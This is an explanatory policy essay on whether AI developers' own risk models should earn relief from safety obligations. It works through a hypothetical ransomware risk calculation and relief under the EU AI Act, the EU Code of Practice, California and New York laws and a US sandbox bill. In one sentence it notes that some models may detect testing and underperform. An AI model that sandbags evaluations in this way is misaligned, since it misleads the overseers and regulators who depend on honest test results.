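# What Developers Should Have to Show Before Their Own Risk Models Earn Relief from AI Safety Obligations

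## What it means to earn relief with an internal risk model

Governments have begun to place safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders test it, publish a summary of the results and report serious incidents. Some rules also offer relief, which means they exempt a developer from a duty or waive, reduce or delay it. A developer can sometimes get relief by showing through its own assessment that its AI model poses little risk. The method it uses for this assessment is called an internal risk model, and it estimates how likely the AI model is to cause a given harm and how severe that harm would be.

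Suppose a developer is ready to release a new general-purpose AI model. The rules call for testing by an external evaluator, meaning one that doesn't depend on the developer financially or managerially. The developer asks to skip the tests. Its staff estimate that criminals using the model would add about $4 million a year to the damage from ransomware attacks on hospitals, and company policy treats anything below $5 million as acceptable. A developer could make a similar request under real rules. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, must use outside evaluators unless the model is "already proven comparably safe" or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

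The regulator cannot directly know whether the AI model is dangerous, so it has to decide whether the developer's assessment is good enough to replace the outside test. This is awkward because the outside test is one of the few ways to find out that the assessment is wrong.

### What a risk model contains

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as harm that arises from a sequence of events. They multiply how often something sets the sequence off, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, a scheme that a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies to cyber attacks. Written out:

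expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × harm per success

Each p is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. The modeller works through the chain once for attackers without AI, which gives the baseline, and again for attackers with it. The difference between the two results is the risk the AI adds.

The hospital case might look like this (all the figures are made up):

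| Step of the attack | Without AI | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the hospital's network | 20% | 40% |
| Reach the backups as well as the main files | 10% | 25% |
| Lock the files before anyone reacts | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 1% | 5% |

Suppose 20 criminal groups make five attempts each per year, and a successful attack causes $10 million in damage. Without AI, one of the 100 attempts succeeds in an average year, so the damage is $10 million. If every group had the AI model's full help, five would succeed and the damage would be $50 million, so the AI would add $40 million.

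The developer then accounts for its safeguards, believing that its refusals, monitoring and account bans deny help in 90% of attempts and that attackers who are denied help have the same chance of success as they would without the model. Ten attempts with a 5% chance of success and ninety with a 1% chance give an expected 1.4 successes, or $14 million. Subtracting the $10 million baseline leaves $4 million, the figure in the developer's request.

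Almost all of that reassurance comes from the estimate that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. The added damage stays at or under $5 million only if they stop at least 87.5%, and it rises to $20 million if they stop half. A regulator who sees only the final figure cannot tell that a small drop from 90% would push the damage above $5 million.

Other weak points are harder to spot. The calculation fixes the number of attempts at 100, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link. With 200 attempts under the same safeguards, the added damage would be $18 million. Errors also tend to occur together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, even though an AI model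 with valuable skills for writing malware probably has them for evading detection too. If expert estimates underrated the AI at both of the first two steps, and the true chances are 60% and 40%, the chain succeeds 12% of the time and the AI adds $11 million in damage even with the 90% safeguards in place.

A risk model can also leave out routes to harm. Murray and colleagues set the term for unmodelled routes to zero for simplicity, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk because of similar omissions. A lower bound is a poor basis for relief because the regulator needs some assurance about how high the risk could be.

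The probabilities come mostly from expert opinion. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and then to estimate how likely an attacker with that system would be to complete a given step. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws values from the resulting ranges many thousands of times and recalculates the total each time, producing a spread of possible damages. Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of expertise.

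Besides misuse by outsiders, harm can come from an AI model acting on its own or from a malicious employee. For AI models that a company uses internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting on the means, motive and opportunity each would have to cause harm. Such a report can support an argument for safety without putting a number on each step.

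### From a capability test to an acceptable risk

A capability test measures what an AI model can do, such as how many of a set of hacking exercises it solves. A risk estimate covers how much harm the model could cause outside the laboratory, with what probability, and over what period. Judging whether that risk is acceptable means comparing the estimate with a limit, which somebody has to choose.

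Developers often judge whether a risk is acceptable directly from the results of capability tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes reliance on capability thresholds as the current best practice among frontier companies for making this judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its capability thresholds served as an implicit tolerance and it described "acceptable" risk vaguely. If a thorough test shows that an AI model cannot help with any step of an attack, the model probably adds little to the risk of that attack. A high score is a much weaker basis for judging risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to attack, how well the targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards hold.

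The EU Code, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has signatories identify risks, analyse each one, and determine whether the risks are acceptable as separate steps. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must add safeguards and repeat the process. They must also describe and justify their acceptance criteria in advance. The Code calls for a safety margin to allow for future gains in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often omit this margin. The hypothetical developer's safeguards have a very thin margin of 2.5 percentage points.

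Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a developer has met such a limit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to write and follow a risk management plan, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. So the company in the hospital case chose the $5 million limit itself, and a regulator who grants its request accepts that limit as well as the company's risk calculations.

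### Four kinds of relief

The broadest relief comes from falling outside a legal category altogether. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, EU law currently applies its systemic-risk duties to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the European Commission for a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption that a model above this threshold belongs in the category. A developer who succeeds no longer has any of these duties.

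Lightening a duty removes only part of it. The hospital developer is asking for this kind of relief, since it would still have to assess risks and report incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes another example, a provision that excuses developers from publishing summaries for AI models that count as "similarly safe or safer". Some lighter duties don't depend on a risk model. For example, the Code also allows small firms to be exempted from some reporting because of their size.

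A time-limited waiver suspends a duty until a date or an event. The choice matters because AI changes quickly. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at their workshop that modellers should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, not just on fixed dates. Such changes include the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. A waiver that rests on a risk model should lapse on the same events.

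Protection from liability, often called a safe harbour, keeps the duty in place but reduces the legal consequences when something goes wrong. Participants in the same workshop suggested it for the narrow purpose of encouraging developers and evaluators to disclose a danger before a fix exists. It is much easier to justify protecting a company because it disclosed a risk than because it calculated that the risk was small.

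A risk model can be good enough for one of these and too weak for another. Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model's quality can be judged only in relation to its use. They say rough estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first, while enforcing a risk threshold may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof and the two errors

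The regulator can wrongly grant relief to a dangerous system or wrongly refuse it to a safe one. In the hospital case, a wrong refusal makes the developer spend money and time on a test that finds nothing, while a wrong grant puts a dangerous AI model on the market with no outside check. A wrong refusal is also easier to detect, because the test goes ahead and its results give some idea of whether it was needed. After a wrong grant, the regulator may have no evidence of the mistake until the harm occurs.

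Two rules shape how often each error happens. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The EU Code sets a demanding but unquantified standard. Signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with simpler ones.

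The effect of the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a fair reading of all the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the hospital developer's AI model is within the limit. If the developer has the burden, it gets relief when the standard is "more likely than not" but not when the standard is 95%. If the regulator instead has to show that the AI model is over the limit, the regulator fails at either standard and the developer gets relief. Under "more likely than not", who has the burden affects the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Under a higher standard, it affects the outcome in more cases.

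The duty to produce evidence is separate from the burden of proof. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to build at least the baseline risk models and outsiders to be free to challenge or extend them. A regulator could divide the work this way and still put the burden of proof on either side.

### Validation, calibration and backtesting

Validation means checking that a risk model is fit for the decision that depends on it. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) write about AI systems that draw conclusions about people, such as job applicants, but their central point, that evidence supports a particular claim for a particular use, also applies to risk models. Their medical example is software that detects an eye disease in photographs. Accuracy at that task does not establish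 that the software can guide treatment in a given clinic. Similarly, evidence that a risk model ranks attacks in the right order would not establish that its $4 million figure is right.

Some validation is possible without data from real disasters. A reviewer can vary each input and see how much the result changes, as with the 90% above, or compare the estimate for one step with an experiment in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. To test their own review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning behind them, and the expert objected to all three. This is evidence that their single reviewer read closely and could spot a planted error, but it does not establish that the other nine figures were correct.

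Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a developer gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. A single event can hardly show whether the developer's forecasts are calibrated, because events with a well-founded forecast of 10% still happen one time in ten.

Backtesting compares a risk model's earlier predictions with what then happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. For AI, Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times the usual damage. If consistent yearly figures show no rise, something in the risk model is probably wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn that backtesting is hard even for cyber attacks, because damage figures vary widely between sources, and that the catastrophes of most concern have not happened.

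### Three positions

The disagreement about relief predates most current rules. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA favoured requiring independent evaluation where warranted, as a check on false claims. It also recorded objections from business groups that standards were lacking and audits were expensive. One of those groups, the Developers Alliance, wrote that "risk should be self-assessed".

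There are three main positions on relief. The first is that a developer should carry every duty until it proves its AI model safe. The second is that regulators should accept the developer's assessment and step in only when they have a specific reason to doubt it. The third is that a developer can earn relief, but only with a risk model that has passed tests, including a comparison of its past predictions with what happened.

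## Where AI rules already give relief on a developer's own assessment

Several rules already let a developer use its own assessment to avoid or reduce a safety duty. They differ most in what has to happen before the relief begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must convince the European Commission before it can leave the category with the heaviest duties. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer can decide for itself that a new model is safe enough to skip an outside test. A bill in the US Congress would grant a waiver automatically if the regulator took too long to answer, according to a group that opposes the bill.

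### Leaving the EU's systemic-risk category

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

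Article 52 lets a developer contest the classification. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the developer may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer does not show this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the model stays in the category.

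The developer must produce the evidence and also bears the burden of proof. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission notes that the developer has to bring the evidence against the presumption, and under Article 52 the developer loses if that evidence falls short. The standard of proof is less clear, because the article does not define "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission could read the phrase as "more likely than not" or as something close to certainty.

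A developer may have to argue for relief before its model exists. Companies plan their computing needs before a large training run, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the total compute in advance and notify the Commission if it is above the threshold. Developers submit their arguments with that notification, so the guidelines accept forecasts of test results, for example from scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller training runs to predict those of a larger one.

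Forecasts like these are unusually easy to backtest. If a developer predicts that its model will solve 40% of a set of hacking exercises and the finished model solves 60%, the Commission can learn that the forecast was wrong before anyone is harmed. This would test only the developer's predictions of capability, not of harm.

The European Commission's guidelines focus on the argument that a model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and the amount of text it can handle at once. All of this helps the Commission judge what the model can do. The Commission's FAQ also mentions arguments that a model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons" but does not describe any.

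Article 52 is therefore a poor fit for the hospital developer, whose $4 million estimate depends mostly on safeguards that don't make the model any less capable. The developer would probably do better to show that its model is well behind the best ones. If the model is nearly as capable as the best ones, the guidelines give little reason to think that a low estimate of harm would be enough.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones also means that its developer can gain an argument for leaving the category simply because other models improve. Suppose a new model is as good at hacking as last year's best model. If the best models have since improved a lot, the new one may no longer match them, even though it would help a criminal just as much as last year's best model did. The comparison is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve the most attention, but it cannot establish that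 the others are safe.

Developers may make many of these claims. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter say they drafted it for about 5 to 15 developers, while estimates suggest that hundreds of models could be above the threshold within a few years. The chairs also supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. A quick procedure would spare developers of ordinary models needless work, but it would also leave a small staff less time to find the mistake in any one claim.

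#### What the developer gains, and from when

If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model reached the threshold. A developer that stops complying while it waits is therefore taking a risk, and it can't gain time by filing a weak claim.

The risk is greater now than when the rules first applied. The Commission announced that it would enforce them from 2 August 2026, including with fines, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has to give the developer a hearing before it rejects a claim. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

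A developer whose claim succeeds still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some of the documentation duties, but only if they are outside the systemic-risk category. A successful claim can therefore also qualify an open-source developer for this exemption, which is not based on risk estimates.

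#### How the developer can lose it

Article 52 sets no expiry date for an accepted claim. The Commission can later bring a model into the category by designating it, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, so the Commission and the experts have to spot any change.

A model can change considerably after a claim succeeds. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer might show that its model is mediocre, then spend six months training it to write better code. The evidence for the accepted claim would then be out of date, although the model would legally be the same one.

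A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and even then the Commission may decline to reassess. If the Commission reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Requiring new reasons stops developers from repeating the same argument, but it also means that a developer whose original assessment was right cannot use this procedure to have the same evidence reconsidered. The provision covers only designated models and does not mention models whose developers tried to rebut the presumption and failed.

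The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' successful arguments or its reasons for accepting them. A model that leaves the category is absent from the list, as is a model that never came near the threshold. Without the arguments, outside researchers cannot compare a developer's claims with what the model later does.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models under the EU Code

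The Code of Practice offers smaller relief that is much easier to get. The Commission and the EU countries' AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its 21 full signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Appendix 2 of that chapter lets a signatory lighten some duties for a new model by comparing it with an existing one, called a safe reference model.

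Under Appendix 2, the signatory makes this comparison itself and doesn't need prior permission from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. The Code doesn't state who bears the burden of proof if the two disagree. But in practice the signatory has the relief until somebody challenges it, so doubtful cases will tend to be resolved in its favor unless the AI Office looks closely.

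#### Choosing the reference model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets three conditions for a safe reference model. One is that the model either has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025.

So an older model can serve as the reference even if nobody put it through the full assessment. A year of use by millions of people, with no serious attack traced to the model, is some evidence that it is safe. But the Code does not require a minimum period of use, so a model released on 9 July 2025 would meet this condition just as one released two years earlier would. It also does not require the developer to show that anyone was looking for harm during that time.

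Older models become less useful as references as AI improves, because a new model must not outperform its reference. A developer could compare a small, cheap model from 2026 with its own best model from early 2025. It could rarely do this for its most capable new model, which would usually outperform every available reference.

The signatory must also know enough about the reference model, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that signatories know this about their own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Few companies share that much with competitors, so most reference models will probably be a signatory's own earlier models.

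The last condition is that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For a model from before July 2025, this is the main protection against a bad choice, but it depends on what is known about the model's risks. A model that few people have studied could therefore meet the condition more easily than one that researchers have examined closely.

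#### Comparing the new model with it

The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a new model might count as similarly safe for harmful manipulation but not for cyber attacks. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each risk, the signatory must first look for new routes to harm, and it must not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those it foresees for the reference model. Suppose the hospital developer's old model could only advise an attacker, while the new one can work through a hospital's network on its own. That is a materially different route to harm, so the comparison should fail even if the two models got the same scores on a written test about hacking.

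The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must allow for measurement errors and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code gives no figure.

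An example shows how much the choice of margin matters. Say the old model solved 62 of 100 hacking exercises and the new one solves 60 (made-up figures again). The new model looks slightly weaker. If the exercises are a random sample of the tasks that matter, and each model gets its own sample, the usual 95% range for the difference between their true success rates is

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

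where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of exercises for each model. This gives −2 ± 13.5 percentage points, so the new model could really be almost 12 points better than the old one. To rule out any improvement at this level of confidence, it would have to solve no more than 48 exercises. With 1,000 exercises and the same success rates, the new model could still be better, but only by about 2 points. A developer that compares the raw scores and a developer that insists on the wider margin could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

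A rule that is too strict would refuse relief to models that are as safe as their reference. Suppose two models are equally capable and the developer runs five independent tests. If ties are impossible, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring lower on each test, and so only about a 3% chance of scoring lower on all five. Without some tolerance, the Code would refuse relief to almost every such model. But the developer decides how much tolerance to apply and benefits from applying more.

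The new model might also score lower, and so look safer, because the developer tested it less well. Test results depend heavily on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model, for example by giving it suitable tools or more time to work. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and underperform. The Code's standards for a full assessment require methods that reduce both problems. For a comparison, putting equal effort into both models matters just as much.

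Finally, the models must have no known differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. The Commission's text lists architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and "affordances" as examples, the last of which include the tools a model can use, how the developer releases it and how many people have access to it. A model with identical scores but weaker refusals could fail this condition, and so could one that has gained the ability to run its own code. A copy of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's website leaves architecture and affordances out of this list, so a developer that relied on that copy could overlook a relevant difference.

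The condition covers only *known* differences, so developers have little incentive to look for others. A company that spends a month looking for new dangers may find one and lose relief it might have kept by running only the required tests. The safety margin should correct for this, since the Code requires signatories to account for missing information, but it would do so only if the AI Office were willing to treat a lack of investigation as a reason for a wider margin.

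#### What the status removes

The exemption from external testing saves developers the most. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and enough time, computing power and access to the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that skips external testing may save about four weeks before release as well as the cost.

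The Code also excuses a signatory that cannot find a suitable evaluator, but only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must also take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not require this for a similarly safe model, presumably because the comparison is thought to have already dealt with the uncertainty. That is true only if the developer did the comparison well.

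Measure 10.2 also gives relief from publication. It requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but exempts similarly safe or safer models. If all of a company's models have this status, it need not publish a summary of its overall safety framework either. The measure doesn't specify whether a model must pass the comparison for every risk to be exempt, or for only one.

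Each form of relief removes a check on the other. An outside test could reveal that the developer had compared the models badly, and a published summary would let other researchers raise doubts. A developer that wrongly treats its model as similarly safe can avoid both. The remaining checks are the AI Office's power to ask for records and, if something goes wrong, incident reports.

The Code's relief is still much narrower than a successful claim under Article 52:

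| Duty | Commission accepts an Article 52 claim | Signatory treats the model as similarly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own risk assessment | Ends | Stays, though some parts may shrink |
| Outside evaluation | Ends | Ends for the risk in question |
| Published summary of the risk report | Ends | Ends |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Ends | Stays |
| Technical documentation and copyright policy | Stays | Stays |

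Companies that don't sign the Code have to show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names Meta as one of them. The Commission expects these companies to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by listing the differences from the Code, and warns that it may send them more requests for information. A non-signatory could argue to the Commission that its new model is no riskier than an old one, but it couldn't rely on Appendix 2 to defend that argument.

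#### What happens when the reference model fails

A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for the new model. If it can't, it must apply all of the Code's duties to the new model and complete every part of the assessment that it skipped or reduced.

This link is sensible because the evidence for the new model's safety is only as good as the evidence for the old one's. But the rules treat a discovery that undermines the whole comparison much like a routine update, and six months is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model without the outside test. The developer must still monitor the model and respond to serious incidents, but Appendix 2 does not require it to withdraw the model or restrict access in the meantime.

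If a developer compares each new model with the last one and disregards a 2% increase in capability each time as minor, the total increase after ten models would be about 22%, which is no longer minor. The Code seems to prevent this. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code's six-month rule implies that a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it, in which case it could not serve as a reference. It would be better for the Code to state this explicitly, because otherwise the relief could cover a larger total increase with each release.

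### High-risk uses in the AI Act

Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives relief in a different part of the law, which covers uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit. The Act normally treats systems for these uses as high-risk and attaches many duties to them. Under the text adopted in 2024, a company can conclude that its system does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people cannot qualify.

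The company decides, as it does under Appendix 2 of the Code. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market and to give the document to national authorities if they ask. A program that sorts job applications by date would be an easy case. One that summarises applications for a recruiter would be harder, because the company could call this preparatory work even if the recruiter rarely read anything else. The company mostly has to describe what its system does and doesn't have to estimate the probability or size of a harm. An authority can check such a description more easily than a figure for the expected damage from cyber attacks.

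### California and New York

The duties in California's SB 53 depend on the developer's size rather than the model's risk. Kodama and Chen explain that the law covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those who also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework as well.

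Kodama and Chen list no exemption for a developer that finds its own model harmless. A company could have excellent evidence of low risk and still have to publish its framework. This avoids most of the difficulties in the EU's rules, since nobody has to decide whether the company's evidence is good enough. The drawback is that the same duties apply to a dangerous model and a safe one of the same size.

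A developer's own assessment still matters because the developer writes the framework. If the framework requires stronger safeguards only above a certain level of capability, the developer's own tests determine whether it needs them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, and false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can also break the law. The state can therefore enforce what a developer has promised, but a developer that promised little has few obligations to seek relief from.

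Large developers have one small way to change a duty. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months by default, but they may choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify the state in writing. The provision, as Kodama and Chen quote it, does not require them to show that the risk is low. A company could use this to report less often, although the state could presumably object that its schedule was unreasonable.

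New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than the California law and incident reports within 72 hours, but Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar.

#### What an audit earns under SB 813

In September 2026, California adopted a separate law, SB 813, that gives some legal weight to outside checks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations", though no developer has to hire one. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and selection criteria.

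If a developer does hire one and is later sued over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The court can consider the audit with the other evidence. SB 813 doesn't protect the developer from liability or reverse the burden of proof, and it doesn't remove any duty under SB 53.

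The provision refers to an audit that somebody has performed, whether or not the developer passed it. A developer could cite a good audit as a sign of care, while a plaintiff could cite a bad one or a warning that the developer ignored. Because an audit might hurt the developer's case, it is more informative than a certificate that can only help. That risk might also deter some developers from being audited.

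The law also defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the hospital developer reviewed its risk estimates every quarter, as its policy required, without checking whether $4 million was realistic. The designated auditors must be able to assess the risks themselves, so an audit could go further, but the definition does not require it to.

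SB 813 includes safeguards against conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay the auditor a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company must not control the auditor. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing auditors because of conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. SB 813 has no rule for audits that a removed auditor had already completed, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give them.

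### Waivers from US federal rules

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for relief from a much wider range of rules. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), based on a copy from February 2026, lists the Act as proposed and not enacted. The bill would create a "regulatory sandbox", run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in which companies could try out products under relaxed rules. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes the bill as a way to experiment with AI policy and as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on the technology.

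According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, an applicant would have to explain how its project benefits consumers or the economy, describe foreseeable risks such as fraud or safety hazards, and outline how it would reduce them. This is a much lighter requirement than showing that the risk is small. The hospital developer could meet it by naming ransomware as a risk and listing its safeguards. On this description, it would not need to show that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, or give any figure at all.

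Waivers would last up to two years, and companies could renew them for up to ten years in total. A company with a waiver would have to disclose it publicly and notify regulators within 72 hours if harm occurred. Renewal could be a useful check, because the regulator could compare the company's description of the risks with what happened under the waiver before extending it. However, a near miss would not obviously trigger the 72-hour notice, so a dangerous product that had caused no harm only by luck might look the same as a safe one.

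Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* reports a public advocacy group's view that the bill would automatically grant a waiver if an agency did not act within 90 days. The group also objected that the White House office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. In the statement announcing his bill, Cruz said that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that AI users and developers would still have to follow the same laws.

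If the group is right about the 90 days, the bill's time limit would matter more than any standard of proof. If an agency received 300 applications and had enough staff to examine only 100 of them in time, the other 200 companies would get waivers without anyone checking their assessments, and the public would bear the risk. Under Article 52, by contrast, the developer keeps all of its duties while it waits for a decision.

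Vehicle regulation has a waiver with a more demanding test. Under Part 555 of the federal vehicle safety rules, a manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a temporary exemption from a safety standard. These exemptions are useful to makers of automated vehicles because some standards assume a human driver who needs mirrors and a steering wheel. One of the several grounds for applying requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle's overall safety is at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption.

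This resembles the comparison in the EU Code, but the manufacturer cannot act on the comparison alone. It has to apply, the public can comment, and the agency must find that an exemption is in the public interest. The agency can also end the exemption early if the manufacturer obtained it with false or misleading information. An ordinary car is also a better reference than most AI models, because people have driven cars for over a century and governments count the crashes. A manufacturer that claims equal safety is therefore comparing its vehicle with a known accident rate. When an AI developer compares its new model with last year's, often nobody has measured the older model's rate of harm.

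## The case for making developers prove safety first

A developer that wants to leave the EU's systemic-risk category has to prove its case, but one that calls its new model similarly safe keeps its relief from safety obligations until somebody objects. Supporters of the strictest position would put the burden of proof on the developer in every case.

### What supporters want developers to show

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable limits, even if nobody has found clear evidence of danger. The regulator would choose which kinds of harm to consider and set a limit for each.

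They illustrate this with example limits. The chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk would have to be below 1 in 100,000, as would the chance of widespread loss of control over AI systems. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for.

These figures have no time period, and it isn't clear whether each limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each model each year, 200 models would together have about a 2% chance of causing such a disaster within ten years, assuming independent risks. If it applied to the whole industry each year, the chance over ten years would be 0.01%. The hospital developer would also need to calculate the chance of a single attack that cripples hospitals across the country,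 which can't be worked out from its $4 million average.

Wasil and colleagues cite a clearer limit for nuclear reactors, whose designs must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. At that limit, 100 reactors would have one such accident per century on average. They also cite aviation, infant cribs and an international standard for electronic safety systems that grades failures by frequency and severity. These examples show that manufacturers in dangerous industries normally have to prove their products are safe. They are weaker support for applying similar numbers to AI, since engineers understand a crib or a reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

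Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which had flown before with unexpected damage to its seals. Feynman warned that the lack of a catastrophe on those flights didn't guarantee that the next one would be safe. On this view, a developer has a gap in its case if it can't explain why its model has behaved well so far.

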